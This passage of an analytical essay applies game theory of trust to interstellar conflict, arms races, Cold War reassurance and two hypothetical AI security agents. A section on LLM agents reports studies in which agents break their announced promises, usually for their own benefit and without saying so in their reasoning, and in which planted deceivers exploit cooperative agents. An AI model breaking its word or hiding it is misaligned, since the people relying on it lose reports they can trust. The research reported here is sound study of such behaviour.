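A neighbor's sudden growth adds to the danger. If there is a 5 percent chance that a neighbor is hostile now, and a 5 percent chance that a benign neighbor becomes a threat before a reply could arrive, the total chance of a threat is 9.75 percent. This assumes that a civilization that becomes able to destroy others will also be willing to. *Dark Forest Theory* notes that human technology has never instantly jumped by orders of magnitude, though one civilization is a very small sample. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes travelers moving close to the speed of light. Little time passes for them while others advance, so a rival can seem to appear suddenly, which gives the travelers a strong motive to hide or strike.

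Sudden growth makes civilizations more afraid to wait, but it also makes a first strike less likely to be decisive. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its strike needs at least another century to arrive. If civilizations can leap ahead in that time, the strike may hit a far stronger target than the attacker saw.

Writers disagree about how effective strikes would be. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) argues that surprise attacks in space would be easy, for example with asteroids, and that the victim might be unable to strike back or even know whom to blame. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) is skeptical of much larger weapons. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release. This is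 a strong objection to galaxy-destroying weapons, but destroying a single inhabited planet would take far less energy.

Agents could cooperate despite slow communication if they could survive each other's strikes. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, a formula in *Dark Forest Theory* implies that the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as the yearly discount rate times the round-trip time in years is at most 1.1. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, this allows a round trip of 110 years, or a neighbor 55 light-years away. At 0.01 percent a year, the neighbor could be 5,500 light-years away. If the first strike destroys the victim, a low discount rate does not help because the victim cannot retaliate.

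### Unseen third parties

Most versions of the argument involve two civilizations, but Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that a civilization can never be sure it has found everyone nearby. An unseen third party might attack a civilization for striking another, or help one that held back.

In one of Dam's examples, a civilization faces a neighbor that is certain to keep attacking. Over three periods, the civilization survives an average of 2.63 periods if it strikes and no third party acts, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. If it thinks there is more than a 44.5 percent chance that a third party will act, some beliefs about what that party would do make another choice better than striking. When the calculation covers two hundred further periods, this threshold falls to 3.9 percent.

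A similar limit, always below one half, applies to doing nothing and to collaborating, so Dam's theorem is not an argument for peace. The theorem also allows for the least favorable beliefs about third parties, so a civilization with good reason to think that others would ignore its strike could still prefer to strike.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, are more hopeful. They argue that if a civilization finds a neighbor close by, there are probably many others it has not seen. Since it has survived among them so far, something may be keeping them from attacking. If both neighbors reason this way, each can assume the other is unlikely to attack, and they avoid the trap.

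*Dark Forest Theory* also tests the argument with two simulations. In one, new civilizations copy the habits of survivors. When a tenth of civilizations were hostile and each strike had a 70 percent chance of success, broadcasting almost disappeared, but so did strikes by non-hostile civilizations. Most targets had not yet found their attackers, so striking them removed few real threats and exposed the attackers to others.

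In the other simulation, civilizations grew at different rates and used the essay's formulas to decide how to act. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68 percent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 percent of their equals. They struck about as often when no hostile civilizations existed. When civilizations had equal and fixed capabilities, none struck first. Strikes nearly stopped when they required a hundred times more resources. The settings are invented, but the results suggest that unequal power and strikes that require few resources can produce the novel's forest without any hostile civilizations.

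The claim that civilizations would hide has critics too. Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that it ignores very powerful telescopes, and asks who would exterminate anyone if everyone were hiding. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, experts call it unlikely that all alien civilizations are hiding in fear, though the astronomer Seth Shostak grants that aggression has "some survival value". The lack of signals from space is weak evidence for the dark forest, since we would also detect none if civilizations were rare or short-lived.

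### Colonies that drift apart

Distance could also divide a civilization from its own colonies. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, argues that colonizing space could make human extinction more likely. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that expansion into space could end in catastrophe. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, lists conflict among the main risks.

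*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post, sets out Torres's reasoning in a longer article. Torres argues that peace requires a common authority or set of institutions, which colonies in space could not build. They would evolve into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking, and messages between them would take too long to support shared rules. Their weapons would also be so powerful that deterrence might fail. Torres does not think democracy or trade could be relied on to keep the peace instead, because nothing guarantees that colonies would be democratic or trade with one another.

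The blog post replies that isolation should make conflict less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over: "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" This is a good answer to fears of conflict over resources, but not to the fear that a neighbor might strike first. Isolation protects a colony from a first strike only if distance weakens weapons as well as communication.

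Cirkovic objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years or decades between nearby stars, which Cirkovic compares to communication in ancient empires. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. He also doubts that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection would keep the aggressive drives that Hobbes saw in people. But fear can cause conflict without such drives, as the arms race model showed.

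Dam notes that the question of whether to strike also arises for autonomous agents on open networks, where they can harm one another without being sure who else is there. Alder's and Birch's agents could exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes their firms to hold a meeting, so delays need not keep them from learning about each other. But an attack over the network can arrive as fast as a message, so distance would not protect them.

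## Promises that cost nothing

The simplest remedy for suspicion is to talk. Before either agent decides whether to send its records, Birch's agent can promise Alder's agent that it will cooperate. But if agents can make and break promises without penalty, a hostile agent can make the same promise.

Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe them as costless, nonbinding, and unverifiable, but argue that they can still have value. A message doesn't affect payoffs directly, but it may change what the listener believes, and the listener's response does affect payoffs. If a lie would lead the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

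### When interests partly agree

Suppose Alder's agent can see how serious an attack is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Birch's agent must decide how much to spend on a joint defense. If both want the spending to match the danger, Alder's agent can report the number and Birch's agent can believe it. If Alder's agent wants Birch's agent to spend as much as possible no matter how serious the attack is, it will always report 100, and Birch's agent will learn nothing from the report.

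In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the cases in between, where the two sides' interests partly align. Suppose Alder's agent wants Birch's agent to believe that each attack is 10 points more serious than it is. Exact reports no longer work, because Alder's agent would add 10 points, Birch's agent would subtract them, and Alder's agent would then add 20.

Vague reports can still be informative. In the standard version of the model, all levels of danger are equally likely and each agent's loss grows with the square of the error. One equilibrium is for Alder's agent to say "minor" below 30 and "major" above it, and for Birch's agent to respond as if the level were 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true level is 20, Alder's agent would like Birch's agent to believe 30. Saying "minor" leads to a response 15 points below that, while "major" would lead to one 35 points above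 it, so Alder's agent truthfully says "minor".

The closer the two agents' interests are, the more precise the messages can be. If Alder's agent wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed.

### Which promises should a listener believe?

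Even when two agents' interests agree perfectly, there is an equilibrium in which talk achieves nothing. If Birch's agent ignores every message, Alder's agent may as well send random ones, and Birch's agent is then right to ignore them. Theorists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This rules out equilibria that survive only if the listener misunderstands a plain and credible message.

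For messages about what the speaker will do, they propose two tests:

- A message is **self-committing** if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do what it said.
- A message is **self-signaling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

If two agents must meet on one of three equally good channels, the single message "I will use channel 2" passes both tests and solves the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both, because the speaker does better by defecting even if the listener believes the promise, and it benefits if the listener cooperates whether or not it plans to keep its word.

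In a stag hunt, a promise to cooperate can pass one test and fail the other. Robert Aumann showed this in 1990 with the following payoffs.

| Aumann's stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The promise is self-committing, because a player who expects its partner to cooperate gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. But it is not self-signaling. A player who means to defect gets 8 if its partner cooperates and only 7 if its partner defects, so it would make the same promise. Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information about what the player will do. The partner has reason to be careful, because cooperating is worthwhile only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that the other player will cooperate too.

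In the notation used for mistrust, Aumann's objection applies whenever g is above 0, meaning that an agent does better by defecting alone than it does when both defect. The objection applies to the exchange of records because Alder's agent would benefit from receiving Birch's records even if it planned to withhold its own.

Farrell had discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann published it, and thought that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling when the speaker has chosen its action before speaking. But if the speaker chooses afterward and expects to be believed, it does best by cooperating, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. Both positions are logically consistent, so only experiments can show which describes people better.

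### Testing the objection on people

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested both arguments with students in Barcelona, using three stag hunts much like Aumann's. In the versions with messages, one member of each pair marked their intended move on a sheet of paper. The students played ten rounds with changing partners.

| Game and order of decisions | Messages promising cooperation | Both players cooperated |
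|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, no message** | – | 16% |
| **Stag hunt, message before action** | 95% | 86% |
| **Stag hunt, action before message** | 82% | 38% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message before action** | 79% | 2% |

Messages worked very well when senders wrote them before choosing an action. Students did not simply feel bound by what they had written, since they broke most of their promises in the prisoner's dilemma. When senders chose their action first, two of six groups almost always cooperated, two soon almost always defected, and two remained mixed. Under the most conservative statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages, which supports Farrell's point about timing.

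The results of an earlier experiment were much closer to Aumann's view. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 people in Manchester played one of two stag hunts. In both, players who cooperated with each other got 1,000 points each, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In one game, a defector got 800 whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to mislead the partner. In the other, a defector got 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so Aumann's objection applied. When messages were allowed, both players announced their plans by computer at the same time.

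| | Objection does not apply | Objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated, no messages** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both cooperated, with messages** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **Both kept an agreement to cooperate** | 93% | 25% |

The second game also requires slightly more confidence in the partner, 87.5 percent instead of 80. That difference probably matters little, because people played both games similarly when they could not send messages.

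Clark and colleagues then tried a third game, in which a defector preferred its partner to defect as well. Promises to cooperate should be most credible in this game, and players did keep most of their agreements. But fewer than half of the announcements were promises to cooperate, and play settled on mutual defection, so honest talk can lead players to an equilibrium that is safer but worse for both.

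Payoffs do not explain why the Barcelona and Manchester results differ. Charness repeated the Manchester game, to which the objection applies, with one written message per pair, and both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. Having two speakers may have made promises harder to interpret. However, Charness also cites an experiment with a game to which the objection does not apply, in which both players cooperated 90 percent of the time with two speakers and 53 percent with one. The students may also have had different expectations of one another. Aumann's objection is a real reason to doubt promises, but it is not enough to predict how often they will fail.

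### Talking to a partner who may be hostile

In these experiments, everyone knew everyone's payoffs. Talk is harder to trust when some players may be hostile, because a hostile player has good reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless show that cheap talk can prevent much of the conflict in their arms race model. In the earlier example, 5 percent of governments were hostile, and fear spread until every government armed. In the version with talk, each government sends one message, conciliatory or aggressive, before deciding whether to arm.

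The obvious arrangement, in which the more aggressive governments send the aggressive message, does not work. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it always ends with everyone arming. Their solution is less intuitive. With the numbers of the earlier example, it divides governments into three groups by their cost of arming:

- **Below 21:** They send the conciliatory message and then arm. This group includes all the hostile governments.
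- **From 21 to 36:** They send the aggressive message. If the other government does the same, neither arms. If it sends the conciliatory message, both arm.
- **Above 36:** They send the conciliatory message and stay unarmed if they receive one in return. Otherwise they arm.

Each group prefers its own message. Hostile governments will arm anyway and want an unarmed neighbor, which they get 64 percent of the time after a conciliatory message and 15 percent after an aggressive one. Governments with high costs want above all to avoid an arms race, and the conciliatory message makes that more likely. Those in the middle care most about knowing what the other will do. A government with a cost of 30 can expect to lose about 25 by sending the aggressive message, compared with about 27 by sending the conciliatory message and arming, and 30 by sending it and staying unarmed.

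Two conciliatory messages stop the fear from spreading because they rule out the middle group, leaving a gap in the range of possible costs. Each government now sees a 25 percent chance that the other will arm. At that risk, arming is worthwhile only for governments with costs below about 33, and all the remaining governments with costs that low were going to arm anyway.

The table below applies the equations in Baliga and Sjöström's model to different shares of hostile governments. Without messages, both governments always arm.

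| Share of hostile governments | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| **1%** | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| **0.1%** | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The chance of peace approaches 100 percent as hostile governments become rarer. With these payoffs, this arrangement breaks down if more than about 8 percent of governments are hostile.

Some neighbors still arm against peaceful governments after sending them conciliatory messages. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can prevent this without bringing back the full arms race, since hostile governments will not reveal that they are hostile. They compare such governments to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Their example of the aggressive message is Ronald Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire." Reagan later concluded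 successful arms control talks with the Soviets.

The result shows what talk could achieve, but talk may usually achieve less. Both governments must understand that two aggressive messages mean peace and that a mixed pair means an arms race. These are odd meanings for such messages, and there is still an equilibrium in which both governments ignore the messages and arm themselves. Baliga and Sjöström later found that outsiders can also use talk to cause conflict, since extremists who send hawkish messages can set off a spiral of fear between two players in a stag hunt.

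### When talk does not help

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach a much bleaker conclusion. The countries in their model are unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if attacking brings a large enough advantage, and each country has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that advantage. The two security agents would be in a similar position if they had slightly different evidence about whether their networks were linked, since exchanging records is a stag hunt on linked networks and a prisoner's dilemma on separate ones.

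Suppose the game is a stag hunt whenever some score is above 0, and each country's estimate of the score is off by at most 1 point. A country that estimates 10 is certain the game is a stag hunt, but this is not common knowledge.

Cooperation then fails for the same reason as under strategic risk. A country with the lowest estimate at which anyone cooperated would see a 50 percent chance that the other would defect. Acharya and Ramsay assume that a country cooperates only if it is more than 50 percent confident that the other will, so this country would defect. The same is true wherever the lowest estimate lies, so nobody ever cooperates.

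Talk does not change this, because a country whose estimate is slightly too low for it to cooperate still wants the other to cooperate, and so sends whatever message makes that most likely. Acharya and Ramsay prove that neither country cooperates if only one can send messages, even if it can choose from any finite number of them. The chance of cooperation is also zero if both can send messages but each has only two to choose from, at least when cooperating requires more than 87.5 percent confidence. They leave open whether a richer two-way conversation could help.

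Aumann's objection applies in both models, since a player who defects always wants the other to cooperate. The models differ in what the players are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government is unsure of the other's private costs, which are unrelated to its own. These costs affect how much a government cares about matching the other's action, so governments with different costs prefer different messages. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both countries are estimating the same fact, and having different estimates does not lead them to prefer different messages.

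Talk should therefore help the security agents more when each is unsure of the other's instructions than when both are unsure how their networks are connected. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the First World War, when countries misjudged the advantage of attacking, but not the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Their result also relies on the same unlimited chain of reasoning as the electronic mail game, and people do not follow that chain at first.

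### Promises among LLM agents

Simple messages can greatly increase cooperation among LLM agents. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a stag hunt in which the group succeeded only if everyone cooperated. The agents never cooperated without messages, but they cooperated 96.7 percent of the time when each could send the others one word before acting.

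Messages were less useful in a game where agents contributed to a shared fund and could pay to punish one another. They raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that signaled cooperation. When contributions earned a much higher return, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

These agents could lie, but none was programmed to. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added programmed liars to the same four-player stag hunt, running 720 trials with models from six families. Each agent gets 10 if all four cooperate. If anyone defects, cooperators get 0 and defectors get 3. Each trial lasted five rounds, and the agents could see all earlier messages, actions and payoffs. In some trials, a simple program replaced one or two agents, always promising to cooperate and then defecting.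 The table shows how often the other agents cooperated, with 20 trials for each row.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deceiver** | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| **One deceiver** | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| **Two deceivers** | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| **One deceiver that defects half the time** | 97% | 62% | 48% |

A defector gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing from a false promise. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply, and the program lied only because the researchers programmed it to. The experiment shows how agents respond to broken promises, but not whether they would break their own.

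The sharp fall in cooperation in round 2 was sensible, because a permanent defector in the group made success impossible and cooperating earned nothing. Surprisingly, many agents kept cooperating. In the main set of models, Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched to defection for good in every trial and earned 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama agents usually did not, and they earned 0.45. After four failed rounds, one Qwen agent cooperated again because the friendly messages "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

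El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax", meaning that more cooperative models lose more when they meet a deceiver. The researchers cannot tell whether the gap comes from safety training, model size or something else. The rule that all four must cooperate also makes deception unusually destructive.

LLM agents sometimes depart from a plan they have announced even when no agent has been told to lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. The models chose a different action from the one announced in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Most of these departures served the model's own interest.

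The figure overstates how often agents break their word, because the researchers assigned the agents their announcements. Some broken announcements also did the group no harm, such as when a player stayed away from a bar that too many players had said they would visit. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, neutral agents broke only about 1 percent of the promises they had made themselves. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses repeated games in which agents plan privately before making their own promises, so researchers can identify lies the agents planned in advance.

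### Telling agents that messages are missing

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see, this time without a deceiver. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbors' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four agents cooperated.

| Messages each agent could see | Prompt described who could see what | Prompt did not |
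|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's** | 70% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that missing messages alone did little damage. Cooperation collapsed when agents knew that some messages were missing, apparently because they began to wonder what the unseen players intended. The agents were more cautious than the game required, since cooperating is the better choice if there is at least a 30 percent chance that the other three will all cooperate.

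The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning the limits, because the prompts differed in other ways. The version that did not mention the limits also left out the number of players, so an agent in the ring could not know that a fourth player existed. It also hid the past actions of players whose messages the agent could not see. The version that described the limits instructed agents to consider what unseen players might have said and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which alone could make an agent more cautious.

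The first row gives an idea of how much the wording matters. Agents in that row saw every message under both prompts, but group cooperation was 30 points higher when the prompt said nothing about visibility. Cooperation was 77 percent under the ordinary prompt, which gave the number of players but did not discuss visibility. Wording can hardly explain the whole collapse, since cooperation also fell from 70 percent to 5 and 0 among the groups that were told who could see what. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing about the visibility limits from the effects of the player count and the added question.

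The trials that combined a star network with a deceiver have a similar problem. The other agents cooperated 28 percent of the time when the central agent was honest and 13 percent when it was the deceiver. The rate was only 24 percent in the star without a deceiver, so a deceiver visibly reduced cooperation only when it was at the center.

Hiding from agents that messages are missing would be a risky way to make them cooperate, because an agent that does not know a fourth player exists cannot account for the chance that this player will defect.

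## Costly signals and step-by-step reassurance

A hostile agent can promise to cooperate as easily as a benign one, but it loses more by passing up a chance to exploit its partner. Suppose Birch's agent finds Alder's customer list unprotected and reports the gap without copying the list. A benign agent loses little by doing this, while a hostile agent loses the customers it could have won. If that loss is large enough, a hostile agent would not find the report worth sending, so the report is a costly signal that reveals Birch's agent to be benign.

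Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list the usual examples of reassuring signals between states, such as cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand and choosing mainly defensive weapons. These steps hurt a state planning to attack more than they hurt a peaceful one, but they can also leave the peaceful state exposed. Offensive realists therefore doubt that useful signals exist. They argue that even peaceful states will avoid restraint if it is dangerous, and that hostile states will fake it if it is safe.

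In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His model gives a way to work out how large those risks should be.

### Kydd's two-round model

Two players play the same game twice. They choose at the same time in each round and see each other's first move before making their second. Each knows only its own type, and both start with the same trust, t. First-round payoffs are α times second-round payoffs, where α can be less than or greater than 1.

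The table shows the second-round payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used to test the model, in thirds of a dollar.

| | Both cooperate | Player defects alone | Both defect | Player cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign player** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile player** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A benign player faces the stag hunt from the opening section on a different scale. In a single round, it cooperates only if its trust is at least one half.

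Suppose trust is lower than that, benign players cooperate in the first round, and hostile players defect. The first move then reveals each player's type, so two benign players will cooperate in the second round and all other pairs will defect. The next table shows what a player earns over both rounds, including what it would earn by imitating the other type.

| Player's type and first move | Partner is benign | Partner is hostile |
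|---|---|---|
| **Benign, cooperates** | 3α + 3 | 1 |
| **Benign, defects** | 2α + 1 | α + 1 |
| **Hostile, cooperates** | 2α + 3 | 1 |
| **Hostile, defects** | 3α + 1 | α + 1 |

A hostile player that cooperates first gives up α, whatever its partner's type. In return, a benign partner will trust it in the second round, when it can defect and get 3 instead of 1. It gains this 2 with probability t, so pretending does not pay when

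α ≥ 2t.

A benign player that cooperates first gives up α only if its partner is hostile. If its partner is benign, it gains α in the first round and 2 in the second. It is willing to cooperate when

t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α,

which rearranges to

α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

With a trust of one third, α must therefore be between 0.67 and 2. If α is 1, a benign player expects 2.67 from cooperating first and 2.33 from defecting, and a hostile player expects the reverse. If α were 0.4, hostile players would do better by pretending to be benign, and if it were 3, benign players would not risk cooperating first.

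| Trust | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| **33%** | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| **25%** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **10%** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **1%** | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The range never disappears, however low trust is. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". To do so, they only have to start with smaller stakes.

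But this calculation from Yoder and Haynes's payoffs also shows that the range becomes narrow. Suppose Alder's agent proposes the first-round stakes and believes trust is 13 percent when it is really 10 percent. The lowest stakes it would propose are 0.26, which is already more than a benign partner would risk.

If α is too low, hostile players sometimes cooperate in the first round, so cooperation becomes weaker evidence. If α is too high, everyone defects. When trust is one half or more, α has no upper limit, but if it is below 2t, both types cooperate in the first round and the players learn nothing about each other. Defecting in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust. Kydd sets it aside because he considers it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough to cooperate would settle on defection.

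### Testing the model on people

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired players at random and assigned their types. Players learned their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The value of α was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were. They earned 50 cents if they guessed correctly.

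The signals worked as Kydd predicts. As the stakes rose, both types cooperated less in the first round, but cooperation among hostile players fell faster. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 percent when it was 2. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperating had been riskier. As a result, two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

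Benign pairs still cooperated much less than predicted. The model predicts that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Across all levels of trust, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent, at an α of 0.6. With high trust, it was 54 percent. With a trust of one third, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes, including 0.8 and 1, where the model predicts complete success.

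Defenders of reassurance can point out that the signals were informative at every level of trust. Yoder and Haynes also note that Kydd's model has a narrower range of suitable stakes at low trust, so it is unsurprising that real players succeed less often when trust is low. Governments may reason more carefully than students. The experiment gave each pair only one chance to signal, while states can try several times.

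Offensive realists can reply that many players were too suspicious to do what was best for them. When cooperating in the first round was the better choice, given how other people actually played, benign players still defected 43 percent of the time. With high trust and an α of 0.6, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 cents from defecting. Players who defected under such conditions guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Their behavior did not change noticeably with practice.

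Yoder and Haynes take a position between the two, arguing that worst-case thinking is irrational but common enough to make cooperation less attractive for everyone else. In their view, offensive realism describes how some people behave but does not show that rational states must compete. The shortfall is hard to dismiss because the researchers chose conditions that favored cooperation.

### What did Gorbachev's concessions show?

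Kydd's main historical example is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in 1985. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarizes Kydd's evidence. Gorbachev's proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles cost the Soviet Union little, and they barely changed American opinion. Four later moves had much more effect:

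- Gorbachev accepted the American demand that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles.
- Soviet troops withdrew from Afghanistan.
- The Soviet Union cut its conventional forces without requiring the West to do the same.
- It accepted the anti-Communist revolutions in Eastern Europe.

Kydd found that trust grew across American opinion, from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Ronald Reagan. His model predicts this, since people discounted the gestures that required little sacrifice and believed the ones that required more.

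However, the concessions were evidence of benign intentions only if a hostile Soviet leader would have been less likely to make them. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic pressure influenced Soviet foreign policy much more than scholars had thought. Wohlforth also writes that standard realist theories would have predicted that a declining Soviet Union would appease the stronger superpower. If so, a hostile leader might have made the same concessions.

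As an invented example, suppose American trust is 20 percent and a benign leader has an 80 percent chance of making a certain concession. If a hostile leader has only a 10 percent chance of making it, the concession raises trust to 67 percent. If economic trouble raises the hostile leader's chance to 60 percent, the concession raises trust only to 25 percent.

Concessions can also reassure a rival without revealing anything about motives. A Soviet Union with fewer troops and no control over Eastern Europe was less able to attack, whatever its leaders wanted. But such concessions are dangerous because they weaken the state that makes them. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal benign motives safely only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defense has the advantage, hostile states will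 also adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from them.

American leaders did not always interpret Gorbachev's concessions as he wanted. *Reply* (Collins, 1999) describes a Reagan administration intent on "pocketing the concessions" and convinced that its own toughness had produced them. Someone who explains a concession this way learns little about the other side's motives and sees a reason to stay tough. Collins adds that Russians later felt betrayed by the West, which partly explains why Russia and the United States failed to build a lasting partnership.

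Even when American beliefs changed, policy did not always follow. The United States agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure the Soviet Union, but it offered only small amounts of economic aid. Walsh attributes this to domestic politics. President George H. W. Bush and the Democrats in Congress had similar views on political cooperation, but Bush favored much smaller economic concessions and could block larger ones. A model that treats each country as a single player leaves out such disagreements. Similarly, Birch's agent could be convinced that Alder's agent is benign but still need permission from a manager who is unconvinced.

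Other scholars put more weight on personal impressions. Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* credits the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the trust that developed between Reagan and Gorbachev. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* finds that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid, personal information that is easier to provide. This is a problem for Kydd's theory because a hostile leader can also be charming.

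The Gorbachev case shows that large concessions and growing trust can occur together. It is weaker evidence that the concessions worked by revealing the Soviet Union's intentions, since economic weakness, lost military strength and personal trust could also explain much of the change.

### Signals that a rival cannot exploit

Many of these signals leave the sender more vulnerable, so benign players hesitate to send them. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that governments can reduce this danger by signaling through domestic policy. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* explains that a government's choices at home can reveal what it wants abroad without giving a rival a chance to take advantage.

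The Soviet Union released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986. Between 1986 and 1988, the number of exit visas it issued to Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. The West could do little to exploit either decision, so Gorbachev could make both without trusting Reagan. McManus and her coauthors argue that such reforms began to build trust before the missile treaty, which Kydd considered the first important costly signal.

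Their model resembles Kydd's, except that part of a player's first-round payoff does not depend on what its partner does. Suppose that part is 60 percent, and use the stag hunt payoffs from the opening section. A benign player that cooperates while its partner defects then gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. If it also defects, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, so it should cooperate even if it is certain its partner will defect.

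With these payoffs, this is true whenever the independent share is above one half. The first-round stakes then have no upper limit, so benign players no longer have to find a narrow range of stakes. This would explain how Gorbachev could begin with sweeping reforms when trust was very low, instead of the small steps recommended in Kydd's model.

A domestic policy is informative only if hostile governments tend to dislike it, and which policies those are depends on the rival. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about his past Communist ties and withheld recognition and support. His government cracked down on Communists and pushed through economic reforms. This reassured the Americans, and Park visited the White House later that year. McManus and her coauthors use the case to show that illiberal policies can also build trust, and that one side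 may cooperate first even though it knows the other will not.

The objection to Kydd's reading of the Soviet concessions also applies to the reforms. Soviet leaders expected greater openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and a leader who wanted a stronger Soviet Union to confront the West might have wanted the same things. The release of dissidents is harder to explain this way.

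Reassurance may also change what a player wants. *Endogenous preferences credible signaling and the security dilemma* presents a model in which a benign player may risk cooperating, and keep cooperating after an unfriendly response, because it hopes to influence its partner's preferences. In Kydd's model, types are fixed, so a player that sees its partner defect in the first round should give up on cooperation.

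### What could an AI agent give up?

Spending money does not by itself make an agent credible. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a benign player that cooperates and a hostile player that defects both get 3 if a benign partner trusts them. Without that trust, both types get 1. A hostile agent would therefore pay as much to be trusted as a benign one, so destroying money in public would not reveal an agent's type. A useful signal has to cost hostile agents more than benign ones, or benefit them less.

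An entry fee can meet this condition if the relationship lasts. Suppose the agents play ten rounds, and a hostile agent can exploit its partner only once before the partner stops cooperating. If the partner is benign, trust is worth 20 to a benign agent and 2 to a hostile one. A fee between 2t and 20t would deter only the hostile agent.

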